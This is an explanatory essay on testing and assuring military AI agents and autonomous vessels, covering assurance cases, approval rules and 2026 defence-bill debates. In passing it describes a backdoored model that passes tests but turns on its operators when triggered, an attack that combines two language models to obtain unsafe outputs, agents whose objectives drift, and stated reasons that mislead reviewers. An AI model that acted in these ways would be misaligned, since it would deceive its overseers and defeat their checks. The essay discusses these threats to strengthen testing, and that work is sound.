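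*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated ship's collision avoidance by training an algorithm to steer two other ships near it. The algorithm was tested on the same 100 traffic situations it had trained on, and it caused a collision in 68 of them. The average over five separate trainings was 66.8 per cent. The reward also encouraged the two ships to steer towards an interception, so the results apply more to hostile traffic than to ordinary shipping.

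The same study shows why a failed search is weak evidence of safety. A different learning algorithm did worse overall, with 54 collisions, but in one situation it made a much sharper turn and caused a collision that the main algorithm had missed. In two other situations, none of the three algorithms could cause a collision. There the researchers had a better reason than the failed searches to think the ship was safe, because the other ships were too slow, too far away or too badly placed to intercept it.

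*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that such searches also tend to find failures that no system could have avoided, and to find the same types repeatedly. Adding expert knowledge to the search produced a wider range of failures. Detailed simulators are slow, so Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, saved time by finding failures in a simple simulator first and then adapting them to a detailed one.

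### From the simulator to the real world

A simulator may produce failures that would not occur in reality and miss others that would. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes 1,294 simulated encounters between a self-driving car and a pedestrian who hesitates while crossing the road. In about 2 per cent, the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, measured between their centres. The researchers then chose seven cases and ran them 23 times on a test track with a dummy.

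| Result in the simulator | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 |
| Safe | 15 | 1 |

The simulator was useful for choosing which cases to try on the track, where it took eight people half a day just to set up the equipment. It was less reliable as proof of safety. In the one unsafe run of a supposedly safe case, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in the simulator. One unsafe run in 15 is compatible with a true rate of unsafe runs as high as 28 per cent.

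Running more simulations makes an estimate more precise, but it doesn't correct for conditions the simulator leaves out. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, 50,000 simulated scenarios narrow the estimated rate of near misses to between 2.7 and 3.0 per cent. That range describes the simulator, and the real rate may fall outside it if the simulator omits something that matters. Comparing the simulator's results with a few hundred real missions can reveal a large error, but when failures are rare, those missions will probably include none.

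### Injected novelty and human opponents

Testers can also change the conditions without telling the designers. Because they know what they changed and when, they can measure how often the system detects the change, which is difficult when novelty arises by itself. In DARPA's SAIL-ON programme, this rate varied widely with the type of change. But a secret change is unexpected only to the designers. The testers still have to think of it and be able to build it into the test.

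Engineers can insert known faults into a team of software agents, for example by altering a message from one agent to another, and trace how far the error spreads. Richard and colleagues suggest using a published list of 14 ways such teams fail as a checklist. The results would show how well the team handles those 14 failures, but might reveal little about how it handles failures that aren't on the list.

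Human opponents can invent a new attack after seeing how a system behaves. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes how engineers spent six days with US Marines, teaching a system to detect approaching people. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The system had learned to recognise people who were walking.

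An attack can also succeed against a combination of systems when each is safe alone. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which a malicious user obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by combining two language models, but less than 3 per cent of the time by attacking either model separately. The experiment was not military, but it is a good reason to let opponents attack the whole system during testing.

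Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, calls for the US military to test AI in this way against battlefield conditions absent from its training. Such tests are good at proving that a weakness exists but poor at estimating how often it will matter, because the answer depends on how skilled the opponents are and how long they try. A team that finds nothing in a week may have been unlucky or think too much like the designers.

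### Eight assumptions that AI agents weaken

All these methods rely on the assumption that the tested system will behave like the one in service. Richard and colleagues examined this assumption for AI agents that support military command and control, such as those planned for the Pentagon's Agent Network. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They identified eight assumptions behind the practices and argue that all eight are less reliable for agents.

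| What testers assume | How an agent can undermine it |
|---|---|
| They can sort behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | Two actions in the same class have very different consequences |
| They can specify the inputs | The agent chooses which sources to consult |
| They know which other systems it will use | Someone connects a new database or an ally's system later |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Each step depends on the last, so small differences grow |
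| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | The agent's memory changes its behaviour without a software update |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its own priorities |
| Tests of the parts predict how the whole will behave | Each part produces a valid plan, but the plans conflict |
| A person can supervise the system | It acts too fast, or in ways too hard to follow |

The first assumption fails in an example where an agent assigns military units to tasks. The agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main force, an hour before that force sets out. A tester might class both proposals as "reassign a unit" and check only the first, but the second would leave the main force exposed when it was most vulnerable.

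When an agent chooses its own inputs, the cause of a failure is harder to find. Suppose an agent that tracks ships uses radar in clear weather and underwater microphones in fog. If it makes more mistakes in fog, the tester cannot easily tell whether the fog or the choice of sensor caused them. Recording every source the agent uses helps, but the tester may also have to repeat the trial with the sensor fixed.

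Memory makes an agent harder to test. In another of the review's examples, an agent maintains a picture of the surrounding sea from one watch to the next. It passes on its inferences along with the observations, and the officer taking over cannot tell them apart. Erasing its memory before every trial would make the trials more nearly independent, but testers would then be testing an agent that no ship would use. If they leave the memory in place, the agent will have changed between the first trial and the thousandth, and the 3/n bound doesn't strictly apply to either version.

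Even an agent without memory can behave differently from one run to the next, and this variation can hide the effect of combining agents. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating agents. For seven of the designs, the reported effects were smaller than the normal variation between runs.

Testing agents separately can miss conflicts between their plans. In an evacuation, one agent might arrange fuel for a noon departure, a second might reserve hospital beds for the evening, and a third might choose a road open only at night. Each plan could pass its own test, but the evacuation would still fail.

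The review explains why existing evidence may not carry over to agents more convincingly than it shows how often that evidence will mislead people. It relies mainly on reasoning about how agents work, and the researchers ran no tests of their own. Classified programmes may already deal with some of the gaps. Several of the assumptions also hold imperfectly for older systems and human staff. But memory and self-chosen inputs are part of what makes agents useful, so developers cannot simply remove them to make testing easier.

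### A sound change of priorities or a misread order

The assumption that the objective stays fixed is especially hard to test, because commanders want an agent to change its priorities when the situation changes. An agent that has reprioritised soundly and one whose objective has drifted can produce the same output. Richard and colleagues found no accepted test that distinguishes the two. Researchers have proposed several measures of drift, but none has become a standard.

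Suppose a planning agent has one convoy to evacuate two towns, and the commander orders it to go first to the town with more critically wounded people. East has six wounded, two of them critical, and West has four wounded, one of them critical. The agent chooses East. The agent then receives a report that West has nine wounded, four of them critical, and switches to West.

The switch is correct, but an agent that had misread the order as "go where there are more wounded people" would also have chosen East first and then switched to West. Nothing in its output would reveal the mistake, and the commander might reasonably trust the agent more afterwards.

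One partial remedy is to make the agent record its reasons. A log can show which reports the agent read, what it retrieved from memory and which tools it used. If the agent never opened the report from West, that report cannot explain the switch. But opening a report doesn't prove that it caused the decision, and a stated reason may be wrong, as when the shopping agent cited a preference that its user had never expressed.

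An agent's plausible reasons can also mislead a reviewer. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which language models judged the work of other agents. Changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the judges' rate of false positives by up to 90 per cent. Reviewers should therefore test the reasons an agent records.

Testers can do this by running the same situation again with one fact in the intelligence changed. They choose the change so that the two readings of the order lead to different towns.

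| Report from West | Correct reading | Misreading |
|---|---|---|
| 9 wounded, 4 critical (the original) | West | West |
| 9 wounded, 1 critical | East | West |
| 4 wounded, 4 critical | West | East |

The second and third versions let testers tell the two readings apart, which the original did not. The testers need to run each version many times, because an agent that chose a town at random would get all three right about one time in eight.

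This method still depends on somebody thinking of the possible misreading. An agent that counted patients as critical only when a report used that word would pass all three versions, and then overlook a patient whom a medic had described as "bleeding heavily". The testers also need to agree on the correct answer. If one officer thinks the order refers to the number of critical patients and another thinks it refers to the single worst case, the testers cannot tell from the agent's choice whether it has drifted. The commander would have to decide what the order means before the test.

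Repeating a real decision requires a record of everything the agent received, including replies from databases and other agents. Testers can then replay those replies instead of requesting new ones. However, if testers alter a report and the agent responds by sending a query it didn't send the first time, the record contains no reply. The testers then have to invent one, which makes the replay partly a simulation.

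A similar experiment can test the influence of memory. Testers keep the situation the same and either remove or alter one item in the agent's memory, or compare the agent with a copy that has no memory. If the choice changes consistently, the memory that was removed or altered influenced it. The method works best if the agent labels each item with its source when storing it, but developers seldom set agents up to do this.

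Armed forces could also keep a frozen copy of the agent as approved, and give both versions a sample of the same live information. A growing difference between their choices would show that the agent had changed, but not whether the change was for the worse. If the agent in service has learned that a bridge is down and the frozen copy has not, the copy will recommend the wrong road, so a person still has to judge each important difference.

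A headquarters could also use controlled changes during an operation. When the agent switched to West, the headquarters could have a copy of the agent repeat the decision with West's critical cases reduced to one. If the copy still chose West, the commander would have a reason to question the switch before the convoy left. But the check would not reveal that an opponent had planted the report, so an agent that understood the order perfectly would pass and still send the convoy to the wrong town.

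## The assurance case and the decision to field

Before a system enters service, someone has to decide whether its test results are good enough. An assurance case is a structured argument that links claims about the system to the evidence for them, so that this person can see the basis for the decision.

Richard and colleagues divide an assurance case into claims, evidence and an argument. The claims state what must be true for the system to be acceptable, the evidence is what testers have observed, and the argument explains why test results support a claim about the system in service. A navy might claim that a boat is safe in winter and hold records of 1,000 successful missions. If all of them took place in summer, the navy still has to explain why they support a claim about winter. Richard and colleagues think that the argument is the weakest part for AI agents, and that a test programme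 can satisfy every procedural requirement without supplying one.

The official who decides also weighs military need, cost and schedule, and usually works outside the test organisation.

### A case for one boat

Suppose a navy wants to rely on the claim "this boat stays inside its assigned area after losing its link". No amount of testing could support that claim, because it covers every sea state and every fault for an unlimited time. A narrower claim is that the boat stays inside for up to six hours if it starts with enough fuel, the current is no faster than 1 metre per second, and the boat is running the software version that the navy tested. Engineers can split this narrower claim into three smaller ones.

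| Smaller claim | Evidence | What the argument assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The boat detects a lost link within 30 seconds | 1,000 deliberate disconnections, all detected | Real losses resemble the deliberate ones |
| It knows its position to within 20 metres | 1,000 comparisons with surveyed markers, all within 20 metres | The satellite signals are genuine |
| It turns back before the edge | A stopping-distance calculation and 1,000 successful approaches to a test boundary | The engine and rudder are undamaged |

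The third claim depends on a run-time monitor that takes over near the edge. At 5 metres per second, with a reaction time of one second and braking of 0.5 metres per second squared, the boat needs 30 metres and 11 seconds to stop. In that time a current of 1 metre per second can carry it another 11 metres, and its position estimate may be off by 20 metres. If the monitor takes over 80 metres from the edge, 19 metres remain in the worst case, so the boat has 19 seconds to start moving back against the current.

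With no failures in 1,000 attempts, the upper bound on the failure rate for each smaller claim is about 0.3 per cent. The chance that at least one of them fails is at most 0.9 per cent, the sum of the three bounds, even if the failures tend to occur together. But each bound has up to a 5 per cent chance of being too low, so the navy can be only 85 per cent confident that all three are right.

Testing the whole boat provides a separate check on its failure rate. If testers cut the link during 300 searches, track the boat from another vessel and see no failures, the rate is probably below about 1 per cent. These trials can also reveal faults in how the parts work together. The Fire Scout that entered Washington's restricted airspace in 2010 was flying normally except for a fault in its lost-link software.

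Suppose an opponent jams the link and transmits counterfeit satellite signals that place the boat two kilometres west of its true position. The boat uses those signals to stay inside its area, so it may be as much as two kilometres beyond the eastern edge. Every test result in the table is still accurate, but the argument fails because it depends on the signals being genuine. Engineers call such a condition a defeater.

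The claim applies only after the boat has lost its link, and that makes this defeater more likely. Suppose that boats receive counterfeit signals on 1 mission in 1,000 and lose their links on 1 in 50, and that an opponent who sends counterfeit signals also jams the link 80 per cent of the time. Among missions with a lost link, the share with counterfeit signals is

0.8 × 0.001 / 0.02 = 4 per cent

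which is 40 times the overall rate. Testers who switch off the radio on a friendly range would never observe this connection.

The navy could narrow the claim so that it applies only while the satellite position agrees with the position estimated from compass and speed. It would then need a second claim about what the boat does when the two disagree. It could also add a radar that recognises the coastline, and test the radar. Or it could accept the risk, which might be reasonable if the area borders open sea, but much less so if it borders another country's waters.

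### Which claims hold up for AI agents

The boat's boundary monitor follows a fixed rule, but AI agents weaken the assumptions behind established tests. Richard and colleagues therefore conclude that the documented methods can't support a broad claim such as "this agent plans evacuations reliably". They think newer methods could support narrower claims if those methods mature.

One such claim covers the agent only in a stated role and stated conditions, such as proposing evacuation routes in one province for a human planner. Makers of self-driving cars similarly declare the roads, weather and speeds in which a car is meant to operate, then measure how much of that range their tests cover. This is harder in war because nobody can list an opponent's options the way they would list types of road.

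A claim can also cover how an agent reaches its answer. Suppose an agent recommends the right road after reading last week's report on a bridge that happens to still be standing. The agent would pass a test of its final answer, but a stricter test could also require it to consult a report less than six hours old before choosing. A program can check the agent's log for this.

Some errors cannot be reduced to such a rule, so some developers have another language model judge the log. Richard and colleagues cite the first benchmark that compared these judges with expert assessments, in which no judge did well on every type of task. Rewording the scoring instructions without changing their meaning also changed the verdicts. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend such judges for exploring results and deciding which cases people should examine, rather than for certification.

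Executable limits are the closest equivalent to the boat's boundary. A checking program sits between the agent and its tools and blocks any order that breaks a precise rule, such as sending an ambulance over a bridge marked as closed. Engineers can verify the rules before fielding, and each check is then only a comparison. This is probably the strongest kind of evidence available for agents, but it covers only what somebody can state precisely, which excludes goals like "get the wounded out safely". The check also relies on the list of closed bridges being correct.

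Finally, testers can measure how much an agent's behaviour varies by running the same task many times with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory. An average across tasks can hide a consistent failure on one of them. An agent that succeeds in 90 per cent of runs across ten tasks might fail one run in ten on every task, or might do nine tasks perfectly and always fail the tenth. A commander planning a river crossing at night needs to know if that is the task the agent always fails.

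Operators can use the measured variation as a baseline to tell a real change in service from ordinary noise. Some monitoring programs update their baseline as they run, so a slow decline may become part of the baseline without raising an alarm. Richard and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed reference as well.

Most of these methods come from recent preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command. The review also left out methods for showing that people can supervise an agent, and it calls this omission the largest gap. Until armed forces measure how well people supervise agents, for example by recording how often operators catch planted errors, a promise of human oversight is evidence only that an operator is present.

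### Evidence that expires

Richard and colleagues propose that evidence about agents should expire under stated conditions, much as a bridge inspection certificate is dated because bridges corrode. They also propose a named owner for the remaining uncertainty. Somebody would then have to keep renewing the decision to field an agent.

A rough calculation shows how much the timing matters. Suppose that each month brings a 5 per cent chance of a change that makes the evidence inapplicable, such as a new jamming technique. The chance that the evidence still applies after m months is

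0.95ᵐ

or 86 per cent after three months and 54 per cent after a year. If an active opponent raises the monthly chance to 30 per cent, only 34 per cent remains after three months. A date that suits a quiet coast would be far too late near a front line.

Events are often better than dates for deciding when an assurance case expires. The case for the boat should lapse when engineers change its software, when it moves to waters with stronger currents, or when anyone reports counterfeit satellite signals nearby. The owner needs the authority to suspend the boat's use, since otherwise it could stay in service after the case lapses.

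Richard and colleagues also describe a rule that adding an agent to a team reopens the assurance case for the whole team, because agents that are safe separately can fail together. The case must also cover corrections, because deleting a false report doesn't fix the summaries an agent has written from it or the plans other agents have based on those summaries. It needs evidence that a correction reaches every plan that depends on the mistake before anyone acts on that plan.

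Requiring full retesting after every small change would encourage developers to put off useful repairs. Richard and colleagues point to the US Food and Drug Administration, which lets medical device makers get advance approval for a limited range of modifications. An armed force could similarly approve weekly updates to a boat's charts in advance but require new trials for any change to its boundary monitor. It is not yet settled how large a change in behaviour should trigger new tests.

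### Who has to approve what

Approval rules decide which systems need a case at all, and they differ in what they cover.

Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, most weapons that can select and engage targets without further human input need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy take part both times. The third is the under secretary for research at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. The directive exempts several categories, including weapons that defend a crewed ship against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

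The directive separately requires developers to verify the hardware and software and to test the weapon realistically against opponents who adapt, even if the weapon is exempt from the senior review. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates after its initial operational testing, testers must check again that its safety features work. A substantial change in its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets can also require a new senior review.

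The Pentagon created the review process in 2012, but *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) reported that no weapon requiring such a review had yet been put forward. The study, written for the research organisation CNA, turned hundreds of documents on autonomy into 565 questions about risk. Buyers could rewrite these as contract requirements, and commanders could use them as a checklist before a mission. One group of questions concerns whether a mission's length or area could invalidate the assessment made beforehand.

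Britain's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive published in November 2024, covers AI throughout defence, including software that never controls a weapon. Each defence organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks. Riskier projects go to more senior decision-makers. Teams must also plan testing and monitoring throughout a system's life, so a model that keeps learning needs continuing assurance.

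Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Pentagon policy also requires legal reviews. Article 36 doesn't mention systems that learn, but guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross advises a new review when a modification alters a weapon's function. This advice is much harder to apply to a classifier that changes a little every week than to a new warhead, because each update may be too small to look like a change of function.

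| | Main coverage | When the software learns or its use changes |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | US weapons with autonomous functions | New testing, and a new senior review if the change is substantial |
| JSP 936 | All AI in British defence | Continued monitoring and reassessment |
| Article 36 | New weapons, means and methods of warfare | No explicit rule on learning; Red Cross guidance calls for a new review if the function changes |

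Article 36 probably doesn't cover an unarmed search boat, even if its lost-link software is poor. The American directive doesn't cover unarmed vehicles or software that only recommends targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, call the omission of such software a critical gap, because the software shapes a decision before a person considers it. They want the directive to require that a named individual be accountable for each engagement involving AI-generated targets, and that the software undergo legal review as a means or method of warfare.

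They also describe a threat that an assurance case can easily miss. Somebody might tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but acts against its operators when it encounters a particular trigger. More of the usual tests would only add to a misleading record, so the case also needs evidence about where the model came from and who had access to it.

### Congress and the test office

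In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the directive's review process into law, so that the Pentagon could no longer change it alone. It would require that operators be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and that records be kept of the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would also forbid using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

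The draft largely followed a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it. It also drew on a proposal from Senator Mark Kelly, who wanted to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The committee also supported autonomy, urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

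The committee wanted a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, one of the less noticed provisions but perhaps the most useful for assurance. Much of what outsiders know about the drone-boat accidents of 2025 came from journalists and unnamed sources. A shared record would let engineers working on one boat learn which assumptions had already failed on another.

The requirement for manual control doesn't help when the link is lost, because an operator can't take control of a boat that receives no commands. The boundary monitor would still have to work unaided.

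The committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The bill stalled on 14 July, when a motion to begin considering it received 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House passed its own version on 22 July. Negotiators worked from the two bills, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the agreed text on 8 December.

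The committee's rules were therefore not law in early December. The agreed bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has a title on research and testing, with sections on regional test hubs, an alternative route for testing selected programmes, and the autonomy of uncrewed surface vessels. No section heading in that title refers to human judgement over autonomous weapons, but the bill has nine divisions, and such rules could appear elsewhere in it.

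Enforcing any such rules would require people. The committee's draft gave a central role to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office independently checks whether military equipment works in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from about 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. He argued that much of its work was redundant or went beyond what the law required, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. In its 2027 budget request, the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

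The armed services have their own testers, so testing would continue with a smaller central office. But the services also want their programmes to succeed, and the central office exists partly to question their results. It would have fewer people to do this just as agents make it harder to judge from tests how a system will perform in service. The bill's section on deputy directors may affect how the office is run, but it would not by itself add analysts.

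Test sites are also in short supply. The House Armed Services Committee proposed a central register of government, university and commercial test facilities, along with the regional hubs. A hub could give the boat's designers access to rougher water or to a range where they can legally transmit counterfeit signals, but someone would still have to decide whether those trials supported the claim.

PRIA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a summary of the Senate bill, describes a proposed robotics command whose commander would have been the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems. Putting testing close to users could speed up repairs, but the arrangement is another possible weakness because the same commander would have been under pressure to deliver working systems quickly.

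### What delay costs, and what haste costs

One reason for faster approval is that, as Sofia and colleagues note, armed forces buy hardware over decades, while software and AI models may need to change within days or hours. They cite the war in Ukraine, where the ability to revise software quickly has affected battlefield results within months. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee likewise complains of slow purchases of new technology and incomplete use of lessons from recent wars.

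Slow assurance can also defeat its own purpose. If a review takes a year and an opponent changes its jamming every month, the finished case describes a threat that no longer exists. Meanwhile, soldiers keep using the older method, which may be more dangerous. If people are driving ambulances under shellfire, every month without an uncrewed vehicle keeps them in danger.

That cost can be set against the benefit of more testing. Let B be the lives a new vehicle would save each month, m the months of further testing, p the chance that the tests would find and fix a serious fault, and H the deaths that fault would otherwise cause before anyone fixed it in the field. Counting only lives, more testing is worthwhile if

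pH > Bm

Suppose the vehicle would save five lives a month and the tests would take three months, so waiting would lose 15 lives. If the tests have a 30 per cent chance of finding a fault that would kill 20 people, they would save six lives on average, and the army should field the vehicle now. If an opponent could learn to trigger the same fault and it would kill 80 people, the tests would save 24 lives on average, and the army should wait. These figures are invented, and in practice the number of people a fault would kill is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on faults nobody has found yet.

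The formula also leaves out who bears the risk. A wounded soldier may reasonably prefer an imperfect vehicle to none, but the families camped beside its route gain nothing from it and have no say. Comparing total lives is therefore a better guide for an evacuation vehicle on an empty road than for a weapon in a town.

Combat will reveal some faults, but it is a poor experiment, even though supporters of early fielding sometimes argue that it will reveal faults faster than any test range. When an autonomous boat disappears, its owners may never learn whether it was jammed, captured or sunk, and the records that would explain the failure are lost with it. Crews under fire have little time to write reports. The opponent also sees the failures and may understand them before the owners do.

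The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) argues that Congress should use the defence bill to protect safety, ethics and legal obligations. Much of that can be done quickly if reviewers concentrate on what has changed. When engineers update the boat's raft detector, they could reuse the evidence for its boundary monitor if they can show the two are separate. Automated tests could repeat the remaining checks overnight. Sofia and colleagues want to demonstrate this kind of incremental certification between 2027 and 2029, so armed forces can't yet count on it.

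Until then, staged fielding is the more defensible way to save time. A navy could first send the boat out in a small area away from borders, with a crewed vessel near enough to retrieve it, and enlarge the area as the boat's record grows. That would get a useful boat to sea months earlier, and the nearby crew could investigate when it failed. Staged fielding is much harder to justify for a weapon that selects its own targets, because even a small first stage could kill people who had no part in the trial.
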